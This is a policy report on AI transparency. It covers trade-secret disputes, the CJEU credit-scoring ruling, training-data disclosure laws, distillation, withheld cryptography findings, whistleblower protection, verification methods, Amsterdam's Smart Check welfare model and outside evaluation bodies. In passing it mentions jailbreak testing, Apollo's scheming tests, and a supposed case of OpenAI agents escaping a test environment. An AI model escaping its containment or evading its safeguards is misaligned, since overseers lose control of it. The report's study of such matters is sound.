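The EU's highest court gave people much more. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the customer's credit score was good. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer the "meaningful information" that the General Data Protection Regulation requires, or at least had not adequately explained why it couldn't. Another Austrian court then asked the EU Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to provide.

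The court ruled on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. According to CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge the automated decision". The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to say how far the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation.

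If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) discusses what this means for lenders. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would endanger a trade secret, and the court rejected such blanket rules. Antunes (2025), in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, concludes that laws that let trade secrets automatically block access should be revised.

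The ruling is final and its interpretation applies throughout the EU, though Austrian courts still had to apply it to Dun & Bradstreet. It is a sensible compromise because someone other than the company judges the claim of secrecy. But an individual customer has to start the process, in this case over a €10 contract, and the ruling gives no right to figures on how the system treats other people.

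### xAI's challenge to California

xAI objects to telling the public anything specific about its training data. In December 2025 it sued to block AB 2013, the California law that requires developers to post a high-level description of theirs. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint, which called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". US courts can treat trade secrets as property, so xAI argued that forcing it to publish them would amount to taking its property without compensation. It also argued that the law unconstitutionally compels speech.

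In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013, California's AI training data law, while xAI's case against it continued. xAI had to show that the law would make it reveal trade secrets, and the judge found its claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Proving that datasets in general are valuable does not prove that a summary of them would give away a secret. Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* stresses that the judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

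Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries, as Hattingh points out, and this counts against xAI. But they may have been able to do so without harm because the law requires so little. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot Grok was trained on their drawings. The summary might name a dataset and the period when xAI collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

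xAI asked a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, on November 18, 2026 to reverse the decision, and the court had not ruled by November 28. A win there would probably pause enforcement against xAI without striking the law down. On the question of speech, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *x.AI LLC v. Bonta* argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products. If the court adopted a stricter standard, many other disclosure laws could be at risk.

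### Copyright exposure

A developer that lists its training data also gives copyright owners evidence they could use in court. Disclosing where the copies came from carries the most legal risk. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each book, after a judge ruled that training on books was lawful but keeping a library of pirated ones was not.

The law on training AI with copyrighted work is still unsettled, which makes companies more cautious. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that 13 authors sought permission to appeal a ruling in Meta's favour, pointing out that judges have disagreed about whether such training is legal. In September 2026 the US Justice Department backed OpenAI in its copyright dispute with The New York Times, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

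When a company withholds information about its training data for fear of being sued, that fear does little to justify the decision, because the people denied the information may have a valid claim. A developer that believes its training was lawful could still reasonably want to avoid years of litigation. But the risk of copyright suits is no reason to hide how much of the data is in each language, or whether the data included the questions in a published test.

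### Copying by rivals

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. If the answers include the teacher's written reasoning, the student can learn the steps as well as the result.

DeepSeek's experiments with its own models show how valuable a model's written reasoning is for training other models. In 2025 it trained an existing model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, its reasoning model. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult mathematics contest, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained the same existing model by reinforcement learning instead. A company that shows its model's full reasoning to every customer may therefore be giving rivals much of what it paid to develop.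 OpenAI cited competitive advantage in 2024 as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1.

The threat of distillation is a strong commercial reason not to publish reasoning in bulk, but users who see only a summary cannot check whether it leaves out a shortcut or a planted hint that affected the answer. The threat doesn't justify hiding the reasoning from evaluators who sign a contract not to train on it. OpenAI let Apollo read the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, for instance. Limiting the number of examples would be poor protection compared with a contract, because researchers at Stanford and elsewhere got good results in 2025 by training on only 1,000.

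### Misuse and the cryptography findings

Some information would help people do harm no matter who released it. Examples include the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and working instructions for getting around the model's safeguards. Disclosing whether the developer tested for such risks, or how often the safeguards failed, is much less likely to help people do harm.

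In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had an unusually good case for secrecy. They had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies announced that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. Both say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

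Publishing the details of the attack now could let criminals use them before anyone is ready. Software companies can often fix a bug within the usual 90 days, but replacing encryption in banks, phones and government systems may take years. The companies withholding the details are also giving up credit for a scientific result, so this secrecy looks less self-serving than most. US officials have urged organisations to switch to newer encryption faster, which they can do without knowing how an attack works.

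Asking the public to take "no immediate threat" on trust is harder to justify. Days earlier, Anthropic had published separate findings on another kind of cryptography, and a panel of outside cryptographers had judged that those findings did not break the US standards. A similar panel could examine the withheld findings in confidence and publish only its conclusion.

The US National Security Agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt cryptography research and restrict further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (*NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, Digg, 2026). The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She favours careful disclosure, but points out that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country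 or a few laboratories. If others find the same weakness, a pause mainly delays the people working on a defence. Her argument is persuasive, and it also counts against keeping the findings secret for long.

### Privacy and competition law

Companies have a strong reason to protect their users' conversations. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and deleting names doesn't reliably make the text anonymous. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon identified one user from her searches.

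Privacy does not justify withholding totals, such as how many people ask for medical advice. OpenAI published such totals in a 2025 study that used software to sort messages so that researchers did not have to read them. Courts can also order companies to disclose the conversations themselves. In late 2025, a US judge in the copyright case brought by news organisations overruled OpenAI's privacy objections and ordered it to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

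Competition law restricts what rivals can tell each other. If AI companies exchanged planned prices, release dates or spending on chips, they might coordinate in ways that harm their customers. Regulators would have much less reason to object if companies warned each other about a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Competition law doesn't stop companies from giving test results to a regulator.

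Companies can lower the legal risk by having a third party collect their figures and publish only combined ones. US guidance for health care, which the authorities withdrew in 2023, accepted such surveys if the data was more than three months old, at least five providers contributed, and none accounted for more than 25% of any figure. Frontier AI companies would find the 25% limit especially hard to meet, because one or two of them could easily account for more than a quarter of the total.

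### Little reward for openness

Many organisations disclose little because they have little incentive to disclose more. For *AI Transparency in Practice*, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) surveyed or interviewed 59 people who build AI systems and have experience with transparency, and found low motivation for it. Leaders rarely made it a priority, partly because they felt little legal pressure, and builders focused on accuracy and debugging rather than on helping affected people understand decisions.

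Only 19 participants finished the survey, and it predates most of the current laws, so its findings are mainly of historical interest. But unlike the other reasons for withholding information, lack of reward still doesn't imply that disclosure would cause harm. The obvious remedy, at least for large companies, is to make disclosure a condition of selling their products.

### Confidentiality agreements and staff who speak out

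Employees often know what a company has withheld, but their contracts usually forbid them to reveal it. A non-disclosure agreement protects particular information, such as model weights or customers' data. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is based on public facts. The need to protect secrets can justify a non-disclosure agreement but not a non-disparagement agreement.

In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when leaving OpenAI, risking nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The same year, OpenAI dismissed two other researchers for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

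A dispute arose in October 2026 over OpenAI's dismissal of safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information. The company did not publicly link the dismissals to METR. Korbak, however, says the company gave communication with METR as the reason, verbally but not in writing, and that Korbak replied, "talking to METR was my job". Wang says the reason given was access to an executive's email. According to Wang, the access had been granted for recruiting, and Wang had asked the IT department to remove it.

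In a joint letter, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking concerns about GPT-6 Astra to the press. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests. OpenAI responded that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

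Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not released its evidence. The researchers feared that their dismissal would be used to end METR's work, but that did not happen, and METR was among the four organisations in OpenAI's November pilots. They also warned of a chilling effect on the remaining staff. This seems plausible whatever the reason for the dismissals, because employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. Written rules on what staff can share would protect employees and the company's secrets.

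US law gives such employees limited help. A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of the law. It would not cover sharing a trade secret with METR, or warning about a danger that is legal. SB 53 does protect some warnings about legal dangers, but the danger has to be catastrophic, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. Late amendments also narrowed the group of employees it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

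Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress had not passed as of August 2026, would protect AI company staff who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to people's health and safety or to national security. Someone who had warned the government that OpenAI's agents could escape their test environment would have had a much better claim under this standard. A version that senators proposed adding to the annual defence bill would also cover contractors. But unpaid embedded evaluators, such as Transluce's staff, might not count as either employees or contractors.

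### Checking claims without full disclosure

Several methods let someone check a claim while keeping the underlying information private, but companies and their critics often argue as if the only choices were publication and secrecy.

The simplest approach is tiered disclosure, which gives different readers different amounts of detail. The AI Act does this by requiring full documentation for the regulator and a summary of training data for the public. Tiered disclosure works only if the regulator has the staff to read what it receives. Another approach is time-limited redaction, which hides a passage until a set date or until the company has fixed a flaw. This is the only kind of redaction that the AI Evaluator Forum accepts in its letter.

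A secure room lets people inspect material they cannot take away. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for authors suing it examine training data at its San Francisco office, on a computer without an internet connection. They could take notes but not copy the data. Secure rooms allow open-ended searching, which most technical methods don't. But the company prepares the computer, and inspectors may have no way of knowing if the company has left something out.

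Privacy-preserving computation produces an answer from data that nobody else sees. Suppose three developers want to publish their total number of serious incidents without revealing their own counts. Each one splits its count into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 40 | −35 | 7 | 12 |
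| Developer B | −20 | 11 | 14 | 5 |
| Developer C | 8 | 30 | −29 | 9 |
| Total | 28 | 6 | −8 | 26 |

Each developer adds up the column it holds and publishes only that total. The three totals sum to 26, the correct answer, but A never sees that B had 5 incidents. A can still subtract its own 12 and learn that the other two had 14 between them, so the method hides more when more companies take part. The method cannot stop a company from entering a false count. Employers in Boston have used the same kind of method to measure the gender pay gap without showing anyone their payrolls.

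Cryptographic proof can guard against some false claims. A zero-knowledge proof is a file showing that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing its secret inputs. A lender could use one to prove that it scored every applicant with the same model, while keeping the weights private. The proof would not show that the model was fair or that the applicants' data was accurate. Proofs are also slow to produce for large models. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports taking up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, one machine would need more than 300 days to prove the 30,000 tests without a failure needed to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000.

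### Using a hash to check a training-data list

A hash is much cheaper. It is a short code that a standard formula calculates from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common formula, always gives 64 characters, and changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different code. A developer could use it like this:

1. Before releasing a model, the developer makes a list of its two million training files, with the source and hash of each one.
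2. It adds a long random number, so that outsiders cannot test their guesses about the list, and calculates the hash of the whole document.
3. It publishes the 64 characters in the model card and keeps the list private.
4. A year later, an author claims that the developer used a pirated library. An auditor receives the list in a secure room, recalculates the hash and compares it with the published one.

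If the codes match, the developer has not deleted the pirated library from the list since publication. To cheat, it would have needed two different lists with the same hash, which take about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find. At a billion billion attempts a second, that is roughly ten trillion years, assuming nobody finds a weakness in SHA-256. The auditor can also hash a sample of the files themselves to check that they are the ones on the list.

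The match does not prove that the original list was complete or honest. A developer that expected trouble could have left the pirated library out from the start. The match also does not prove that the developer trained the model on those files and no others, that it had the right to use them, or that customers are using the same model.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check whether a model was trained on the data its developer lists. The developer saves checkpoints during training, and the auditor repeats a few short stretches of it with the listed data. If the result is close to the next checkpoint, the developer probably used that data for that stretch. If it is far off, something is missing from the list or the records are false. A small amount of unlisted data could still go unnoticed, and the auditor would need access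 to the weights, the data and enough computing power to repeat those stretches.

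## The part played by civil society and affected communities

Secure rooms and published hashes help only people who are allowed to use them and know what to look for. Most people affected by an AI system have neither the permission nor the knowledge, so they depend on what organisations tell them and on campaigners, journalists and advisory councils to ask questions for them.

### Four roles

People outside an organisation can receive information about its AI system, be consulted on it, investigate it, or share in decisions about it.

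Receiving information demands the least of civil society and affected communities. A welfare applicant in the Netherlands can look up some of the government's algorithms in a public register. This helps only if the applicant knows the register exists and if the entry is accurate, current and written for non-specialists.

An organisation that consults people is free to ignore their advice. Amsterdam consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates about Smart Check, an algorithm for screening welfare applications. Members of such a council need to see plans while they can still be changed. They also need time, payment and someone independent to explain the technical parts.

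Investigators test the system or its paperwork themselves, as the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports did with Smart Check. They need code, data or a way to query the system, as well as programmers, lawyers and funding for months or years of work.

People who share in decisions have a formal say in the outcome. Not-Equal's *Community Panel* describes how a British research network asked citizens to set criteria for judging research proposals and help choose which to fund. Such a panel needs everything a consulted group needs, plus a rule stating which decisions it takes part in and how much its view counts.

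### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Smart Check is an unusually well-documented case that involved at least three of these roles. Lighthouse Reports investigated it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and their account appears in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Amsterdam began designing the system in 2019, the year it emerged that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could do this kind of screening fairly.

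When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can request bank records and visit the person's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was supposed to take over this screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

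The model scored each application on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age. The developers chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up separate contributions from the features, so staff could see what had raised a score. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

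The city also assessed the system's effects on privacy and human rights, and listed it in the national register. In January 2023 Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents, and the city handed them over immediately. The newsroom had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere, as it recounts in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

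### What the bias tests found

Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures of fairness for the city's first model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

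The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. When groups differ in how often their applications warrant investigation, an imperfect model generally can't treat them equally on all of these measures, so someone has to choose which to prioritise. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is a judgement about who should bear the consequences of mistakes, and welfare recipients are at least as qualified to make it as data scientists.

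To reduce the bias, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to everyone else. It did the opposite for cases that had not warranted investigation. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged both groups at almost the same rate. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened, and the city did not notice because it had not tested for parenthood.

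The city also ran the same kind of test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do. It found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### The council that said stop

City staff first presented the plan to the 15-member Participation Council in the autumn of 2021, about two years after design began. After the council's feedback, the city reduced the number of variables and dropped age. But two more meetings did not persuade the members, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". They argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

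The city went ahead with the project after its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would have supported it, and thought there was "too much emotion" in the group. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the group was wrong to oppose the project.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, pointed out that equal error rates for migrants overall could hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. Elected city councillors heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt the city was informing councillors rather than asking them to decide.

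### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. (The two published accounts disagree on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications in parallel. If they did not, the comparison with caseworkers is less direct.)

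The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The reversal is harder to explain, but some of it could be chance, since the sample was small and Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them. With a gap of 22%, that would be 88 women and 72 men, and chance alone would produce a difference that large nearly one time in five.

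De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What openness changed

The city's openness let outsiders check its account. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from handing over individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals by group. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it knows of no earlier arrangement like it. The tests revealed the bias against parents. The journalists had to trust the totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the figures largely matched its internal reports.

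It is less clear that openness stopped the system. The journalists published in June 2025, about a year and a half after the pilot ended. The city stopped because it did not like the model's measured performance. Openness may still have helped indirectly. Groot Wassink later told councillors that some parties would rightly have criticised him for a pilot that showed enormous bias. An official who expected nobody to see the results might have given the team its extra year.

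The city's openness did not give welfare recipients any power over whether it built the model. They had asked the city to stop 20 months before it did. The city then went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose biases its own tests had revealed. It promised a report on those biases but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

The Participation Council did not last long either. The city abolished it in January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) attributes this to an evaluation that found the system was not working properly. It does not mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the council's objections were the reason. The abolition left welfare recipients without a formal council for about a year.

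### Public algorithm registers

The Dutch government launched its Algorithm Register in 2022. Public bodies use it to describe the purpose of their algorithms, the data the algorithms use and how staff supervise them. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,450 descriptions on June 5, 2026, about 40% more than in July 2025, from 513 affiliated organisations. Public bodies had classed 41 of the systems as high-risk and 653 as "impactful".

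Nobody knows how many systems are missing from the register. In December 2024 the Open State Foundation (2024), which campaigns for open government, estimated that the register contained 2% of the government's impactful algorithms. That figure depends on a guess at the total, so the tax authority's count of its own algorithms is more reliable. According to a 2025 paper from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the authority had identified 84 impactful algorithms and published 35 entries, though some entries covered more than one algorithm. The customs service had published all 48 of its impactful algorithms.

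Coverage is also patchy. By June 2026, Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, while Maastricht, Zwolle and Dordrecht had joined the register but published none. Only two of the 25 regional health services had published anything. As with New York's missing hiring audits, an outsider can't tell whether an organisation has no algorithms to report or has not yet reported them.

Registration is not a general legal duty. In Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), the responsible minister judged that it was not yet the right time to make it one. Ministries had promised to register their high-risk systems by the end of 2025, and the minister had asked government auditors to check how complete and accurate the register was.

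Register entries need checking for accuracy, as the one for Smart Check shows. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* correctly marks the system as out of use and was edited in September 2025, yet it still claims that the model treats groups more equally than current practice and judges applications better than staff do. It describes the pilot as if it were under way and omits the results. A resident who relied on the entry would conclude that the city had abandoned a fairer and more accurate system. By contrast, Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients* lists Rotterdam's discontinued welfare algorithm as high-risk but leaves the field for an impact assessment empty.

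Even with a perfect register, applicants would learn only that a system exists, not how it scored them. Registers are probably more useful to people who study many systems at once. In *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, Bagchi (2025) used the national register as one source to check how the ten largest Dutch municipalities comply with privacy law.

### Investigating without the developer's help

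Most organisations are less cooperative than Amsterdam. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that Dutch authorities usually refused to let journalists and researchers see their welfare algorithms, citing privacy and intellectual property. Rotterdam agreed to share the outline of its model and accidentally included the training data, which was the most revealing part. Amnesty International spent two years studying Denmark's welfare algorithms. Its researchers told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that a supplier cited confidentiality when asked about its contracts.

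Records requests work mainly on public bodies. To study private companies, investigators can ask users to donate data. For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), the non-profit Mozilla recruited more than 37,000 volunteers to install a browser extension, which they used to report 3,362 videos they regretted watching. YouTube's algorithm had recommended 71% of these videos. Because the volunteers chose to take part, the study can't show how common such recommendations are, but outsiders couldn't have seen them without users' help.

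Investigators can also set up test accounts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did this for *Fake Friend* (2025), posing as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and obtaining advice on subjects such as self-harm and extreme dieting. Its staff then sent 60 prompts repeatedly through the API and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers to be harmful. This shows that the safeguards often failed, but it doesn't measure how often a real teenager would get harmful answers, because the researchers wrote the prompts to test the safeguards and the API gave the model no information about the user's age. Using invented identities can break a company's terms of service, so campaigners need a safe harbour as much as academics do.

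### Explanations that people cannot use

The people affected by an AI system may not be able to use the information an organisation releases about it. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies that tested AI explanations on users. Three discussed accessibility, mostly for colour-blind people, and only one included participants who reported a visual impairment. The most common explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, usually present their results as charts.

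The researchers then built a website that predicted traffic flow and explained each prediction in four ways, using a simple and a detailed version of each of the two methods. They designed it around an invented user, a traffic manager blind from birth. Six accessibility experts, some with sight loss, tried it first and recommended adding a written description to every chart.

Ten people with sight loss signed up for the next session, but only three took an active part. All three found that the simple versions gave them a better overall understanding, although the detailed ones contained more information. They preferred paragraphs or short points to complex charts. Tables were hard to picture even when a screen reader announced the row headings. One participant said the information was readable but its significance was often unclear to someone completely blind.

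Three people are too few to settle which format is best, as Peixoto and colleagues acknowledge. The participants were also guessing what a fictional traffic manager would want, which may differ from what they would want after being refused a loan or benefit themselves. The literature review is stronger evidence. If almost nobody tests explanations on blind people, a company could meet a legal duty to explain its decisions and still leave many blind people unable to challenge them.

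### Unpaid, late and without effect

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein classed informing and consulting people as "tokenism" if they have no power to make sure that anyone acts on their views. Sloane and colleagues made a similar criticism of participation in AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), warning that organisations can use people's unpaid work to make a project look legitimate.

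Smart Check partly fits this description. The council joined late and influenced the list of variables but not the decision to proceed. openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city's advice to staff, presents the case as an example of participation and credits the council with "valuable input", but does not mention that the council's main input was to ask the city to stop.

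Payment is the easiest of these faults to correct, but it is not entirely simple. Wages could reduce a welfare recipient's benefits, and members paid by the city may hesitate to criticise it. Amsterdam's new advisory council, set up under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), offers members an expense allowance capped at the tax-free limit for volunteers. City staff also have to explain policy questions to members and help write their advice. This support should make the work easier, but it leaves members relying on the city to explain its own plans.

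The new rules require the city to inform the council adequately and on time, and to explicitly weigh advice that arrives within the deadline, normally six weeks. The advice is still not binding. A reasonable argument for this is that elected officials answer to all residents, while the council represents only some. That argument is weaker for Smart Check because the elected councillors were not asked.

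The main benefit of involving people early is that they can question a project's purpose before anyone has spent money on it. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A city is unlikely to adopt a suggestion like that once a fraud model is ready for its pilot.

Affected people are harder to represent when the system is a general-purpose model, because it affects many groups whose interests conflict. Smart Check affected people who applied for welfare in one city, and a council of 15 could plausibly speak for them. A chatbot with a billion users affects patients, pupils, job applicants and people who have never used it. No panel could represent them all, and a developer could easily pick the members most likely to agree with it.

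*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh et al., 2024) responds to this problem by proposing that participation be organised closer to particular uses. People in a field such as medicine or journalism would agree on requirements for the models used there, and people affected by a specific product would help shape it. Amsterdam already works this way on a smaller scale. Residents with impaired mobility are helping to design an AI route planner, and a residents' panel has followed the development of a system that recognises objects in street images.

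This seems the most workable answer, but it leaves some important choices with the developer. Welfare recipients could help decide whether their city should use a chatbot to answer questions about benefits, but they could not make its developer train the model on more Dutch or test it for errors that matter mainly to people on welfare. Outside evaluators might not test for those errors either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most.

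## Bodies and agreements for joint work

Whether outside assessment reaches those harms depends partly on who sets its terms. Companies, governments and independent groups have all set up or proposed ways to study AI systems together, and they differ mainly in how they answer five questions:

1. Who chooses what to study?
2. Who pays?
3. Who gets access?
4. Who decides what to publish?
5. Who can enforce the terms?

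A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. In OpenAI's November pilots, for example, Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI decides what Transluce's staff may see, and no outsider can overrule it.

### Assessment at the developer's invitation

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its members use outside assessors, for three purposes:

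- **Confirmation.** The assessor checks the developer's own work. It might rerun some tests, or ask whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology.
- **Robustness.** The assessor tests the developer's safety claims with methods of its own, which can include trying to break the safeguards.
- **Supplementation.** The assessor provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

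The Forum considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model is near or past a dangerous capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with making a biological weapon. It also recommends outside help when a developer introduces a new kind of safeguard, or when tests need specialised or classified knowledge. For a model far from any threshold, a limited check of the developer's own work may be enough.

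The developer brings in the assessor and decides when the work happens and how deep it goes. This is reasonable for supplementation, which is close to ordinary consultancy, but a weakness for the other two purposes, because the developer's own tests usually determine how close a model seems to be to a threshold. A developer that underestimates its model could conclude that it doesn't need the outsiders who would have corrected the mistake.

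### Shared methods from governments

Governments have so far concentrated on how to test models and who is qualified to do it. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a network of government institutes from nine countries and the EU. Its members, which include the United States, Japan and Kenya but not China, founded it in 2024 as a network of "AI safety institutes" and have since renamed it to emphasise measurement.

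The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests that software can grade. Under the guidance, evaluators should first decide why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure, then check that the test measures it and make a serious effort to get the model to perform at the level they want to know about. If another language model grades the answers, evaluators should compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

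The guidance doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, how to interpret results, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as Apollo's tests for scheming. It also excludes tests of agents, though the members say much of the advice applies to them and plan to give agents particular attention next. Starting with automated tests makes sense if they are among the first that new evaluators run, as the members expect. But the guidance is voluntary and gives evaluators no right of access.

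The Canadian institute has also published advice that evaluators should state an evaluation's purpose and methods clearly but withhold details that could help people misuse a model, such as successful jailbreaks or test material about weapons.

The EU's code of practice expects developers of models with systemic risk to use qualified, independent outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a plan by its AI Office to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should have expertise in the risk they are testing for, and the developer should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July 2026. The office published its response in October and says its views may still change.

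Under this plan, someone other than the developer could judge that an evaluator isn't good enough or isn't independent. Two details will determine how much that matters. The first is how financial influence is defined, since a strict definition could exclude any evaluator that earns most of its income from the developer. The second is the code's exception for developers that look for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. Stricter requirements may make that exception easier to use, at least until there are more evaluators.

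### The White House accord

The US government has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

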